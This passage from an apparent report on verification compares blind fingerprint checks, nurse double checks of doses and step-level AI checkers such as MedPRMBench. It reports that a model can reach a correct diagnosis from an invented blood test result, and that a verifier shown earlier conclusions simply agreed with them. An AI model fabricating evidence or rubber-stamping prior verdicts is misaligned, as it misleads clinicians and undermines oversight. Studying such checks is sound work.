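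The FBI adopted most of this in a different form, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). Making realistic decoys took too much time, so the laboratory instead introduced blind verification for cases with a single conclusion (identification, exclusion or "inconclusive"). The mix of conclusions keeps the verifier from assuming a match. A supervisor picks a verifier from another team and provides a photograph without the first examiner's marks. The examiners interviewed said they couldn't guess the earlier conclusion. Verifiers in the ordinary check still know that conclusion, but a single identification now has to pass both kinds of check.

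### How many errors a second examiner would catch

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. They knew which pairs came from the same finger, and took the non-matching pairs from difficult database searches like the one that produced Mayfield's name.

Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, or about 0.1%. No two examiners made the same false match, and in five of the six cases a large majority of the other examiners correctly ruled out a match. An independent second examination would therefore probably have caught all six errors.

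Missed matches were much more common. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. If every pair were equally likely to cause this error, two examiners would both make it in

0.075² ≈ 0.56%

of cases. Ulery and colleagues estimate 0.85%, because some pairs are harder than others. A second examiner would thus repeat about 11% of the first one's missed matches (0.85/7.5) and disagree with the other 89%. Many laboratories don't verify exclusions at all, partly because there are so many of them.

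These figures estimate what independent examiners would catch. The experiment had no group of verifiers who knew the first result, so it can't show how much of the benefit depends on hiding that result. Six false matches are also too few to rule out an occasional pair of prints that nearly every examiner would wrongly match, as they might have with the Madrid print.

### Revealing information in a fixed order

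Blind verification hides the first examiner's answer, but Green had no earlier answer to see. He was influenced by Mayfield's print, which he needed for the comparison. Linear sequential unmasking deals with this by controlling when a reviewer receives information. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) explains that the reviewer starts with the evidence itself, before seeing the suspect or a theory of what happened. For a fingerprint, the procedure is roughly this:

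1. The examiner sees only the crime-scene print, marks its features and notes any distortion.
2. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two. At the FBI, any feature noticed at this stage goes on a second photograph, so the first record stays as it was.
3. Other relevant information follows.

An expanded version of this procedure covers evidence that doesn't involve a comparison. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) lists three criteria for the order in which an expert should see information: how strongly it could bias the expert, how objective it is and how relevant it is. The expert should not see information that is irrelevant to the task. A forensic pathologist, for example, should examine the body before hearing other information about the case.

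Much evidence shows that context can change an expert's verdict. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. It also describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners tended to abandon their own earlier match decisions after receiving information suggesting that the match was a mistake. These findings show why the order of steps matters, but they don't measure how many errors a fixed order prevents. The Inspector General judged that recording the clear features first would likely have prevented the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

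The same approach could give the checker the context that isolated step checks leave out, but only after it has committed to an answer. In the lease example, a program could first give the checker the end date and the notice clause, and store its answer of 1 May. It would then reveal the plan's date of 31 May, and finally the emails, in case the landlord had agreed to shorter notice. The model might stick to its first date too firmly, since Armstrong's experiment showed that even a one-word answer can influence a later one.

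### Double checks of medication

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Suppose the order is 15 mg per kilogram for a child weighing 12 kg, and the first nurse wrongly calculates 280 mg. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the dose from the order, gets 180 mg, and only then compares results. In a primed check, the first nurse says the dose is 280 mg and asks the second to confirm it.

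Independent checks turn out to be rare. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses, with step-by-step instructions for both nurses. The observers recorded the following:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
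| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Where hospital policy required a double check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with one and 71 without. The rates are high because the study counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for timing errors. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the researchers found that double-checking had no significant effect on errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The estimate is imprecise because only 231 doses went without a full double check, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

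Nurses also double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it. These doses had 29 errors per 100 with a double check and 37 without, and the adjusted difference was significant. Nurses may have chosen the right moments to ask for help, or the ones who asked may have been more careful in general. Almost all of these voluntary checks were primed too, so priming doesn't seem to make a second check useless. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or roughly 133 hours a day across the hospital for the required checks.

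The wider literature doesn't settle the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. No study measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replies that six of the 13 studies never tested for a link with errors, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the checks fail.

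A more recent randomized simulation tested independent checks directly. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with errors planted among them, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, a pair would have caught about 89%, since 1 − 0.337² ≈ 0.89.

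Only experienced nurses benefited from pairing, catching 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did worse as the first checker in a pair than when checking alone, apparently because they relied on their partner, which psychologists call social loafing. The trial compared pairs with single nurses and had no primed pairs, so it doesn't show what independence itself adds.

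A signature doesn't prove that a nurse did the double check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation with nurses and doctors, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive. An automated checker that returns only "pass" leaves the same doubt, which is a reason to require it to return the recalculated dose too.

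### Step-level checkers for medical AI

Medical AI also needs checks on the reasoning, because a model can reach the right diagnosis from invented evidence. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which step 5 includes an invented blood test result, steps 8 and 9 rely on it, and the final diagnosis still names the right tumor. A grader that looked only at the diagnosis would approve the answer.

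The benchmark has 6,500 medical questions, each with one sound and one faulty line of reasoning. Language models made the faulty versions by inserting 14 kinds of errors, such as changing a number or removing a safety check. Eighty-six physicians then reviewed the labels on the steps. In a blinded sample, two physicians agreed on whether a step was faulty 84.7% of the time, so even experts find some steps debatable.

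Zheng and colleagues, however, adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They dropped 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions because the corrections lacked that support. Some of those questions may have contained errors that doctors can recognize but models can't, in which case dropping them would make the benchmark easier for models than real clinical work.

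The checkers label each step as sound or faulty. They are given the patient's case and the preceding reasoning, so they do not check steps in isolation. The table shows results on the faulty lines of reasoning, in percent. The overall score is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying faulty steps and one for identifying sound steps. For GPT-5.4 and Med-PRM, the share of sound steps passed is an estimate based on their other two figures and the proportion of faulty steps.

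| Checker | Faulty steps caught | Sound steps passed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 79.0 | about 74 | 75.4 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 85.7 | 15.9 | 39.0 |
| Med-PRM (2025) | 83.8 | about 40 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by Zheng and colleagues | 75.7 | 95.2 | 86.6 |

Med-PRM, a verifier trained to score medical reasoning step by step, caught more faulty steps than GPT-5.4 but rejected over half of the sound ones. The small Qwen model did best overall, but it had trained on 6,870 other questions with errors inserted in the same way. Its lead over GPT-5.4 may therefore not hold for mistakes that a model makes by itself.

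Expert labels improved the training. With the physicians' review, the Qwen model caught 76.7% of faulty steps, averaged over three training runs, compared with 70.1% without it, and it raised false alarms on 2.1% of the sound lines of reasoning instead of 5.6%. Omissions were hard to catch here too, even with the review. The model caught only 53.4% of errors in which a necessary earlier step was missing and 68.8% of those involving a missed safety check, compared with 97.5% of wrong numbers.

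The effect on final answers was small. Zheng and colleagues had three models write 64 answers to each question in two sets of medical exam questions. Using the Qwen model's step scores to weight the votes raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points over a simple majority vote. Picking the answer with the best step scores did worse than a majority vote in five of six comparisons. Because a majority vote involves no grading, these results don't show whether step checks are better than having a model grade each answer as a whole.

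### What carries over from people to models

Hiding the first verdict makes sense for models as well as people, though partly for different reasons. A model has no supervisor to please, but in Song's pilot a verifier that could see earlier conclusions only agreed with them. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested a counterpart to recording an answer before seeing the claim, and found that hiding the draft improved fact-checking.

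Decoys may work better for testing models than they did at the FBI. A program can change a date in a sound step within seconds and mix the altered step in with real work. If the checker passes most of these altered steps, its approvals mean little. As with other planted errors, the checker's detection rate on decoys will probably be higher than its rate on real errors.

It is less clear whether social loafing carries over to models. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) describes experiments in which people verified fewer automated decisions in a chemical plant when they had a partner. In one experiment, two people together checked no more than one person alone. Whether or not models behave this way, a prompt doesn't need to mention another checker.

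The comparison with people fails most clearly when both checkers are copies of one model. Two nurses have different training and make different mistakes, whereas two calls to the same model share its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and differ only in their prompts and in the random choice of words. Zheng and colleagues asked four leading models for five sets of verdicts on each of 800 questions. Combining the five sets changed a model's overall score by at most 0.87 points.

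Different models are only a partial remedy, because their errors overlap too. From the figures of Ulery and colleagues, the correlation between two examiners' missed matches is

(0.0085 − 0.075²) / (0.075 × 0.925) ≈ 0.04,

while Kohli measured 0.39 among nine language models. The tasks are very different, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But it is a reason not to expect a second model to catch as much as a second examiner.

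The nearest human equivalent of a fresh session with the same model is a fingerprint examiner who sees the same prints again much later. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 30% of their missed matches, while a different examiner would repeat about 11%, though the prints behind the two figures may not be equally difficult. They repeated none of their four false matches. A fresh session likewise gives a model another chance to catch a random slip, but not a wrong maximum dose it learned in training.
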